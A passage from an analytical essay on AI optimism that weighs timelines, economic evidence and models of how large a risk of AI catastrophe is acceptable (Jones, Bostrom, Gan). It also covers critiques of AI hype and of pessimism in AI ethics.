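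A "normal" technology can still be transformative. One that did as much as electricity and the engine together would count, even if it took fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that the change will be sudden and that people will lose control of AI. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

METR's results on judgment and Naam's figures on real work both fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by AI's weakness on open-ended tasks. AI research fits it much less well, because an AI company that wants to automate its own research doesn't have to wait for customers, hospitals or school boards to adopt anything. If the sudden change starts there, slow adoption elsewhere may delay the benefits more than the dangers.

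### The American economy so far

The economist Jason Furman estimates that America spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. A paper discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects $10.3 trillion of such spending between 2025 and 2032. But Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that the buildout has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending now exceeds its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that pays for imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The buildout and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

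These figures measure demand, meaning what people spend on building AI and what they spend from their gains on AI shares. Forecasts of explosive growth are about supply, or what AI enables people to produce. Furman leaves supply out of the calculation and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". The estimate also comes from a single Federal Reserve model, and Furman notes in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses.

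Federal Reserve economists take a similar view of productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think its recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees. He thinks the economy is entering a "harvest phase", Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. On this theory, reorganising around a new technology at first costs firms more than the technology earns them, and the gains come later.

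Small economic effects from AI now are weak evidence against large ones later. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and that figure tripled every year, it would still be below 1 point after two years but above 8 after four. But the same numbers don't support the claim that explosive growth has begun.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts rated AI on a scale where electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. On average, they gave AI a 35% chance of being an 8 by 2040, and another 35% chance of being a 9 or a 10. That is higher than the roughly 20% chance that their median answers imply for artificial general intelligence by 2039. Averages and medians are not quite comparable, but many of these experts seem to think AI could transform the world without being better than professionals at everything.

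### Will the change be good?

Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely, 48% (about a third of all respondents) gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. In separate questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording.

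The survey is three years old, only about 15% of the people invited took part, and being able to train a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on what governments will do with it. Still, the answers are useful evidence against sorting researchers into cheerful and gloomy camps. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the same mixture of hope and fear among users of Claude, including an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts and fears losing the ability to read them unaided. A survey can't determine how much danger a person can expect and still be an optimist.

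The 2026 panel answered a different question, about AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Among the experts, 57.5% thought a positive effect likely, as did 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42% of the public. But that period ends in 2046, before the median date that either the experts or the superforecasters gave for artificial general intelligence. Many of them may have been approving only of the AI they expect before it, so we can't conclude that they would welcome what comes after. Even within the twenty years, 68.4% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

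### Anthropic's staff and the public

People who build AI are more excited about it than most people are. This could be because they expect more from it or because they view the same future more favorably. In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

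The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. So the staff seem to have a much higher estimate of what AI will be able to do, rather than a more optimistic theory of the labour market.

According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the employees. At 17.1% a year, an economy doubles in about four and a half years. Even the public's figure is more than twice America's usual growth. Respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, so both figures depend on the model. Acemoglu's model would give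 much smaller numbers for the same beliefs about saving time.

None of this shows whether the staff think the world will be better in 2030. An employee could expect 17% growth along with mass unemployment and a serious chance of disaster, which is close to what the head of the company has publicly predicted.

### Facts without values

In Danaher's argument for techno-optimism, forecasts bear mainly on the premise about facts and partly on the premise about technology's role. They can't establish the premises about values and evaluation. Suppose everyone agreed that machines will do all paid work by 2050. Danaher would welcome this, while Gheaus and Herzog would worry about what people would lose besides their wages. A more accurate date would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the outcome is good.

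On Königs's account, forecasts supply the probabilities of outcomes but not how good or bad each one is. An earlier date by itself doesn't change whether AI is favourable, only how much good or harm it does. If AI will cure cancer, getting it ten years sooner saves a great many people, and if it will kill everybody, everyone loses ten years of life.

The size of the change also determines how much we can learn from the past. If AI is a normal technology, the record of electricity and vaccines is a fairly good guide, and it favours the optimist. If AI leads to explosive growth, that record is much less reassuring. Optimists sometimes use whichever view is convenient, promising the end of disease within a decade and then answering worries about safety by saying that people were once afraid of trains. But a technology that could end disease that quickly would be too unlike a train for the comparison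 to offer much comfort.

### How long there is to prepare

The date can still affect the odds of a good outcome, because it determines how much time people have to prepare. Danaher's agency-based optimism depends on people building good institutions, which takes time. The agreement to protect the ozone layer came thirteen years after chemists warned that it was at risk. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the first bomb. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to get from proposal to law, and companies then had more time to comply. If the median expert is right about 2050, there is time for something like the nuclear treaty, but if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there isn't time even to pass a law like the AI Act.

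Suppose someone thinks that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it arrives late and a 50% chance if it arrives early. If she thinks an early arrival has a 30% chance, her overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80%, or 71%. If she raises the chance of an early arrival to 70% after seeing METR's results, her overall chance of a good outcome falls to 59%. She has become less optimistic without changing her mind about AI's dangers or what a good life is. This is why evidence of rapid progress can alarm the AI Futures Project even though it delights Kurzweil.

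Anyone whose optimism depends on human choices has reason, on balance, to regret shorter timelines, because it is hard to think of an institution that people would build better in one year than in ten. More time doesn't always help, though. Governments can waste it, as some may have done while waiting for carbon removal, and people may not build safeguards until they can see the danger. If AI progress were slower, more countries and companies might also learn to build the same AI, so an agreement would need more signatories.

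The timelines also depend on human choices. Lifland and colleagues forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they call for such a slowdown in the same article. Their date doesn't prove that a slowdown is impossible, because they assumed there wouldn't be one.

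## How large a risk of catastrophe can an optimist about AI accept?

Slowing AI down may make it safer, but it delays any cures that AI would bring, so an optimist must decide how much danger is tolerable. Königs thinks a 20% risk of extinction is plainly too much, but leaves open how small the risk would have to be. Economists' and philosophers' estimates of the acceptable risk range from under 1% to 97%, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what success would be worth, and to whom.

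### The break-even point

Suppose the status quo is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and success is worth *s*. If AI succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise kills everyone, its expected value is *p* × *s*, which is better than the status quo if it is more than 1. The largest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 1/*s*.

| Value of success (status quo = 1) | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
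|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |

By this rule, a technology with an 80% chance of success is favourable if success is worth more than 1.25 times the status quo. Something that might end disease and poverty could easily be worth that much. Königs needs a further premise to call the technology unfavourable, and any one of at least three would be enough.

He could appeal to risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, and many would still refuse if winning gave them an extra year on top of that.

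He could also say that there is a limit to how good life can get. If a healthy person in a rich country already has most of what makes life worth living, perhaps no invention could make that life 1.25 times as good.

An optimist could also count future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but might gain little from building AI now, because they could have had it anyway. Suppose the welfare of people now alive counts for 1 and that of all later people for 1,000, and that building AI now doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Success is then worth 1,002, the status quo 1,001 and catastrophe 0, so the largest acceptable risk is about 0.1%.

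Someone who rejects all three premises and has no other objection to the gamble should call the 80/20 technology favourable, even if that sounds like Königs's cynical joke.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies how much a limit on the value of wealth matters. Jones, an economist, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it only to find out which assumptions matter. The society decides whether to run the AI for another year as follows:

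1. Estimates of what Americans will give up to avoid small risks of death imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000. This is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.
2. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10%, so it is worth running.
3. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they will give up more of it for a year of life. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the risk costs as much as the growth brings, and the society should stop.

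If the risk is 2% a year, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, and the society should never switch the AI on.

When the society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, known as the curvature of utility. If utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before, the society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

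Economists describe the second case as γ = 2, where γ measures aversion to risk. If *c* is consumption and today's American average is 1, then with Jones's figures welfare is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and can never exceed 7, however high consumption goes. Infinite wealth would be worth only 7/6 of the status quo, so the break-even rule would allow a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. Jones gets half that, about 7%, because ordinary growth would bring half of the benefit without AI.

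*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites estimates of γ that are mostly above 1, which implies a ceiling of this kind. But such estimates come from people's choices among existing goods. A king in 1800 couldn't buy a modern anaesthetic at any price, so his purchases couldn't show how much he would have valued one. If AI produces things as new as that, the ceiling may be higher than Jones's figures suggest.

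### Why longer lives matter more

In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when the AI starts. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk the society should accept.

| What AI brings | Almost logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
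| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% and 200-year lives | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For a cautious society, going from fast growth to infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but doubling people's lifespans raises it a great deal. Extra wealth adds little once welfare is near the ceiling, while an extra year of life adds a full year of welfare. Even after Jones discounts later years, a 200-year life is worth a third more than a 100-year life. That alone makes *s* 1.33 and the acceptable risk 25%.

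If AI doubled lifespans, Königs's 80/20 technology would be worth the risk even by the most cautious column in Jones's table. Longer life is therefore a much better reason to take a large risk than the nearly free goods Andreessen promises. But it is also one of the less certain promises, since curing many diseases would not necessarily slow ageing.

Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. When Jones discounts the future less, the limit for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. This increase depends on the assumption that later generations can have longer lives only if the present generation takes the risk. If people could build the same AI more safely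 in fifty years, most later generations would get the longer lives anyway. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out this possibility.

### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument from longer lives much further. He counts only the interests of people now alive, an approach philosophers call "person-affecting". He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die within a century or so.

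Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, it would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of 1,400 years left. This makes *s* in the break-even rule 35, so building superintelligence increases life expectancy unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, *s* would be 1.5 and the limit 33%.

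These figures compare launching now with never launching, but a launch can also be delayed to make it safer. Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting a year reduces it by about 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year. They would have had an 80% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch, so their deaths lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points, which roughly cancels the gain in safety. In this example, the best delay is about eight months.

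The waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary widely with the speed of safety research. The last column below follows from Bostrom's formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
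| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

On this model, the answer to Königs's question depends on how quickly safety research is reducing the risk. A 20% risk is acceptable if that research has almost stopped, but much too high if another year of work would halve the risk.

Later versions of the model add impatience, some risk aversion and a better quality of life after success. They also assume that researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have such a system, then usually pause for a few months or years before releasing it. In one scenario, where the system is ready in five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months.

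Bostrom's basic model exaggerates the harm of short delays. A 2.5% yearly risk of death gives people an average of 40 more years only if the risk is the same at every age. Most deaths occur in old age, and 170,000 deaths a day add up to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the model uses the real death rate, which rises slowly as people now alive grow older, the best wait in the eight-month example is about ten years. The correction matters less in the later versions, where delay also postpones a better quality of life.

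### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom admits that a person-affecting view leaves out much that matters. In 2003 he argued that when we also count everyone who might live in the future, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought this omission ruined *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments mostly serve people who are already alive, and that it is worth working out what a moral view implies even if one doesn't fully accept it.

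That is a fair defence of the exercise, but even modest concern for the future changes the result. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. Even at the death rate Bostrom uses, they could then wait nearly eleven years in the eight-month example, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Concern for the future also weakens the comparison with surgery. Jonas made an exception for desperate gambles to save humanity, but Bostrom's dying patient doesn't fit that exception well, because individual people die and humanity replaces them. Growiec and Prettner make a related point about Jones's model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. They suggest that we may reasonably fear the first more, because extinction would leave no one to have children.

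Caring about future people doesn't always favour delay. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself by other means if it never builds superintelligence, and a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should then prefer an AI with a 5% chance of destroying humanity to no AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder compared such dangers and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people would accept a higher risk, and if safety research makes AI look safe enough for them, they may launch it before it is safe enough for everyone else.

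### Who agreed to the operation?

Nobody could opt out of an extinction caused by AI the way a patient can refuse surgery. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls of Americans can't show what the rest of the world thinks, but they make it hard to claim that people have consented to the risk.

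Bostrom can answer that waiting also overrides people's wishes. A woman with a year to live might accept a 50% risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure, but she has no say if everyone else decides to wait. Still, most people think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them, so those who want to take the risk have more to justify.

We can't require everyone's consent to every risk, because then no plane could fly over a house. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that we may expose people to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. People under a flight path put up with a small danger, but they can also fly, and other people bear similar risks for them. To meet this standard, the developers of a dangerous AI would at least have to make sure that its benefits reached everyone it endangered.

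Average life expectancy doesn't show who gets the benefit. Suppose that only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the others still get 40. The average is 176 years, so the break-even rule allows a 77% risk, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. Bostrom notes that we can also interpret the risk as the share of people who die, and a LessWrong reader used this reading to construct a more extreme case. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's model doesn't imply that anyone should do this, since it measures only life expectancy. But the break-even rule needs a rule about fairness to go with it, because it treats killing 97% of people the same as exposing everyone to a 97% risk of death.

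Fairness can also be a reason to take the risk. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones's model gives a similar result for the poor. With γ = 2, an AI that brings 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk is worth running for anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year. That includes most people in the world but not the average American. The result assumes that the growth reaches the poor. The decision will probably fall to a few politicians and heads of AI companies, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to take such risks.

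### Odds that nobody knows

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction from AI by counting past cases. This matters because in Jones's model, under logarithmic utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it. The AI researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed disagree about the risk by far more than one percentage point.

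Physicists have faced a milder version of this problem. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes a dispute around 2000 over whether particle colliders might create "killer strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. One assessment put the chance at no more than 2 in 100,000. Multiplied by the world's population, that allows for about 100,000 expected deaths, and vastly more if we count future people. Physicists had evidence that colliders were safe, since cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but we have no such evidence for superintelligence. AI could save far more lives than a collider, which justifies accepting a larger risk, but a 1% chance of extinction still means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

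Uncertainty about the odds is also a reason to learn more before acting. Suppose the status quo is worth 1, success is worth 1.5, and the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 2% or 60%. The average risk is 31%, so launching now is worth 0.69 × 1.5, or about 1.04, slightly better than the status quo. If a test could first reveal the true risk, we could launch only in the safer case, and the expected value would rise to about 1.24. Bostrom finds that even fairly poor tests help in his model, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

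The break-even rule also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. Several LessWrong readers doubted this, because an AI that obeyed a cruel ruler could keep people alive in permanent servitude. Suppose there is an 80% chance of success, again worth 1.5, and a 20% chance of extinction. The gamble is worth 1.2. If there is instead a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a tyranny worth −10, the gamble is worth 0.7, and an optimist should turn it down.

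### Building it more slowly

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that can slow down without stopping for good. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% risk of losing control permanently. It can instead start by using all its computing power for safety research, then follow its original path up to a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a one-year delay reduces the share needed to follow that path from half to an eighth, and the company can use much of the rest for further safety research.

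Even if safety research is much less productive than Gan's main scenario assumes, this plan reduces the risk to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years. If we count a permanent loss of control as worth nothing, full speed is better only if the delay destroys at least about 73% of the value of success.

Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements, and nobody knows how productive safety research is. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the main scenario assumes, no policy can keep the risk below about 1% a month without delaying AI by more than a year. A year matters because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about that long to catch up.

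More money for safety research could also reduce the risk, perhaps without much delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases considered, even if future generations count for nothing. In America, 1% of GDP is about two fifths of what the country spends on data centres and their equipment.

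Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could move research to secret military projects, let chips improve until a sudden leap in AI becomes possible, or start as a short pause and become a permanent ban. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but such outcomes would have to be quite likely to outweigh a large gain in safety. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. If we ignore the people who would die while waiting for superintelligence, the pause is worth it unless it has more than about a 16% chance of becoming permanent, even if never having superintelligence would be as bad as extinction.

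Critics of a moratorium say that countries would cheat, because each would gain from racing ahead while the others waited. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model of rival powers to argue that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. This is plausible if Tegmark is right that nobody can win a race to build uncontrollable AI. But a government that thinks the risk is only 1% may still prefer to race, so an agreement depends partly on governments reaching similar views of the danger.

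## Do hopes, fears and interests distort what people say about AI's future?

Governments can't agree on how to limit AI until they agree on how dangerous it is, and most of the people who could advise them have something at stake, such as company heads who need investors and academics who need publications. Optimists accuse their critics of making a living from alarm, while critics accuse the optimists of selling shares or preaching a religion. Both accusations have some truth, but past forecasts suggest that people's motives are a poor guide to whether they will be right.

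### Promises that raise money

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of promises, and mostly leave aside whether the promises are true. They call promises "performative" because, as Nerlich (2017) explains, people who describe a future in a certain way prompt others to act, for example by investing, and so help to bring that future about. One example is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s, the chip industry published road maps setting out what suppliers had to deliver, and by when, to keep the prediction true.

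Similarly, a company's promise of human-level AI can make success more likely by attracting money and researchers. This applies Danaher's point about useful beliefs to companies.

For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. The field had by then lost much of its early optimism because patients might reject the organs or catch animal diseases from them. Scientists close to the work were often unsure about it in private but made forceful promises in public. Brown and Michael explain that these scientists know as researchers how often experiments go wrong, but as entrepreneurs they have to raise money.

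Entrepreneurs can also gain from a promise that fails. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $1 billion, and a bold announcement triples its value. If she then sells half her stake, she gets $150 million instead of $50 million, and she keeps the money even if the product never works. Later investors bear the loss, and if the product was a medical treatment, so do any patients who were waiting for it.

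One of the people Brown and Michael interviewed wondered whether the field would ever have a second phase. That phase has now begun. Since 2022, surgeons have given living patients hearts and kidneys from gene-edited pigs, and some of the kidneys have worked for months. Investors can lose money by investing too early, even when the technology they hoped for is possible.

Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI than the public does, so most of them seem to believe what their leaders say. The main problem at AI companies therefore doesn't seem to be that people privately doubt what the companies promise in public. Anthropic's staff could still be biased, because many own shares in the company and people who think AI is about to change everything are more likely to apply for a job there.

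In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for the influence of interests by comparing Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published a few weeks earlier. Barkett finds four similarities. Each author denies being a prophet but makes prophecies, presents advanced AI as the next step in history, admits the risks without becoming less optimistic, and implies that his company is needed for things to go well. Barkett infers that the similarity comes at least partly from the position they share, because competing companies would gain from sounding different.

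That is plausible, but people with the same job may also tell the same story because they have seen the same evidence. The third move is also nearly impossible for an honest optimist to avoid if ignoring the risks is reckless and discussing them absorbs them into an optimistic story. Barkett more usefully asks how people outside the companies could challenge these visions. METR's study of Anthropic's research is one answer, though the company's redactions show that outsiders still depend on its permission.

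Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AI are harder to check than ordinary hype. Hype about a product usually ends when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" consists of promises that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time, so nobody can test it now, and it can attract investment for much longer. This describes some of the industry's promises well, but it doesn't fit a forecast with a date and a definition, such as Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029, which can be checked when the date arrives. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that artificial general intelligence isn't technically feasible, but an analysis of what its promoters say can't establish that.

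### Heaven and alchemy

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected a perfect one to replace it, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's version, evolution and exponential progress replace God, and a machine running a copy of the mind replaces the resurrected body. Geraci also thinks these promises bring researchers prestige and funding.

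AI forecasters do resemble religious groups that set dates for Christ's return, but the resemblance would be more damaging if the forecasters ignored evidence. The American preacher William Miller calculated that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October, and the failure of the first date was their only reason for changing it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence about AI came in, before any of the dates had passed, so whatever they hope or fear, they are responding to something other than a failed prediction.

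In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) prefers a comparison with alchemy. Alchemists also sought wealth and eternal life, and the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on their search for the philosopher's stone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar comparison in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison is a good warning to anyone funding the search, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible. In 1980, physicists in Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold. The alchemists were right that one metal could become another, but wrong about the method and the cost.

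Farrell was reviewing *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the science writer Adam Becker attacks what he calls "the ideology of technological salvation". Becker's best arguments are about facts. For example, he points out that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live than Mars, which has poisonous soil and hardly any air. We can check this without knowing why anyone wants to go to Mars. Becker is also sceptical about superintelligence, but AI has advanced so much since 2025 that readers need newer evidence on that question.

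### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the ideology a longer name. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven movements lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence:

- **Transhumanism** and **Extropianism**, which want technology to overcome human limits
- **Singularitarianism**, which expects superintelligent machines and wants to bring them about safely
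- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, which wants to spread intelligence through space
- **Rationalism**, an online movement devoted to better reasoning and closely linked to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky
- **Effective altruism**, which tries to do the most good with limited resources
- **Longtermism**, which gives great weight to people in the far future

Gebru and Torres trace this bundle of ideologies back to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe because nobody can specify its intended behaviour precisely enough to test it, and they want engineers to build systems for particular tasks instead.

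The acronym was in use, and had drawn replies, before the paper appeared. In 2023, the technoprogressive advocate James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the critique to a conspiracy theory and complained that it overlooks the left's futurists. Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* (2024) that the label lumps together groups with very different views.

The bundle has some historical support, because the movements shared many members and Bostrom has been prominent in several of them. But membership is a poor guide to what someone wants done about AI. Kurzweil is looking forward to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building it. What people propose today also needs to be examined directly, whatever its link to eugenics. Forcing parents to have particular children is wrong whatever its advocates call themselves, but offering everyone a drug against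 ageing isn't eugenics, even if Huxley might have approved of it. The paper's strongest argument is the one about testing, which doesn't depend on the seven movements.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, uses the TESCREAL critique to attack the people who now have money and power. SpaceX, valued at more than $2 trillion, relies heavily on the prospect of superhuman AI in its pitch to investors. Its head, Elon Musk, predicted this year that within five years AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined. Maréchal calls the underlying beliefs "bonkers" and complains that politicians accept the conclusion that AI will transform everything without discussing the stranger ideas behind it, such as uploading minds to computers.

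Investors should know that Musk profits when they believe his forecast. But someone who rejects strange ideas such as mind uploading can still expect artificial general intelligence as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. Maréchal describes it as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, while the institute's definition requires only that it beat good professionals at their work for a reasonable price.

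### The pressure to find problems

Academic critics of AI have interests too. Königs (2025), in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, argues that the way universities organise the field pushes its members towards pessimism. The argument starts from three features:

1. **Subject matter.** Most philosophers try to answer open questions, such as what justice is. AI ethicists mainly comment on new technologies.
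2. **Positive impact.** An unwritten rule discourages papers that merely report good effects. A paper arguing that ChatGPT is good for educational justice, because it gives everyone cheap access to learning materials, would strike reviewers as odd.
3. **Incentives.** Academics must publish and win grants to keep their careers going.

Together, these features leave AI ethicists with little to write about except problems. Königs grants that they can also propose solutions, argue that a colleague's worry is exaggerated, or discuss whether a machine could be a friend. But solutions presuppose problems, and replies usually get less attention than the papers they answer.

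He then concludes that the overall picture is one-sided, because it mostly leaves out the benefits. He compares the field to a traveller who comes back from England and mentions only the bad weather, the expensive hotels and the poor trains. Everything she says may be true, but her listeners will get the wrong idea of England.

The picture is probably also biased toward exaggerating the problems. People trained to look for problems tend to see them where there are none, and people with a strong incentive to defend a position sometimes go beyond the evidence. Optimists may also avoid a field where they would have to write mostly about dangers.

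One-sidedness and bias are different faults. Suppose ethicists examine 100 uses of AI, 20 of which raise a serious problem, and only papers that report a problem get published. If the ethicists make no mistakes, they publish 20 papers, which are all negative but correct. If they also see a problem in a quarter of the 80 harmless uses, they publish 40 papers, and half of them are wrong. In either case, a reader cannot tell from the papers alone how many uses were harmless.

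Königs has more evidence for one-sidedness than for exaggeration. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review, also found that the literature gives far more weight to risks than to benefits, and added that many papers repeat earlier ones without supporting their claims with data. That is consistent with exaggeration but doesn't prove it. Königs gives two examples of exaggeration. He thinks ethicists worry too much about medical AI that can't explain its diagnoses, since human doctors often can't fully explain theirs and what matters most is whether the treatment works. He also doubts that autonomous weapons create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is to blame for a wrongful death, because the commander who deployed the weapon is still responsible. He acknowledges that both examples are controversial, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

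Königs compares the field's troubles with the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated well-known experiments in psychology and medicine and often failed to get the same results. He admits that ethics has no equivalent of a failed replication, so his case rests on incentives. But many ethical warnings include factual claims that people can test. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial systems that guessed people's sex from photographs. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies then improved their systems. The paper's findings were correct, even though it was the sort of negative paper that the incentives reward.

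### Would a biased field be useful?

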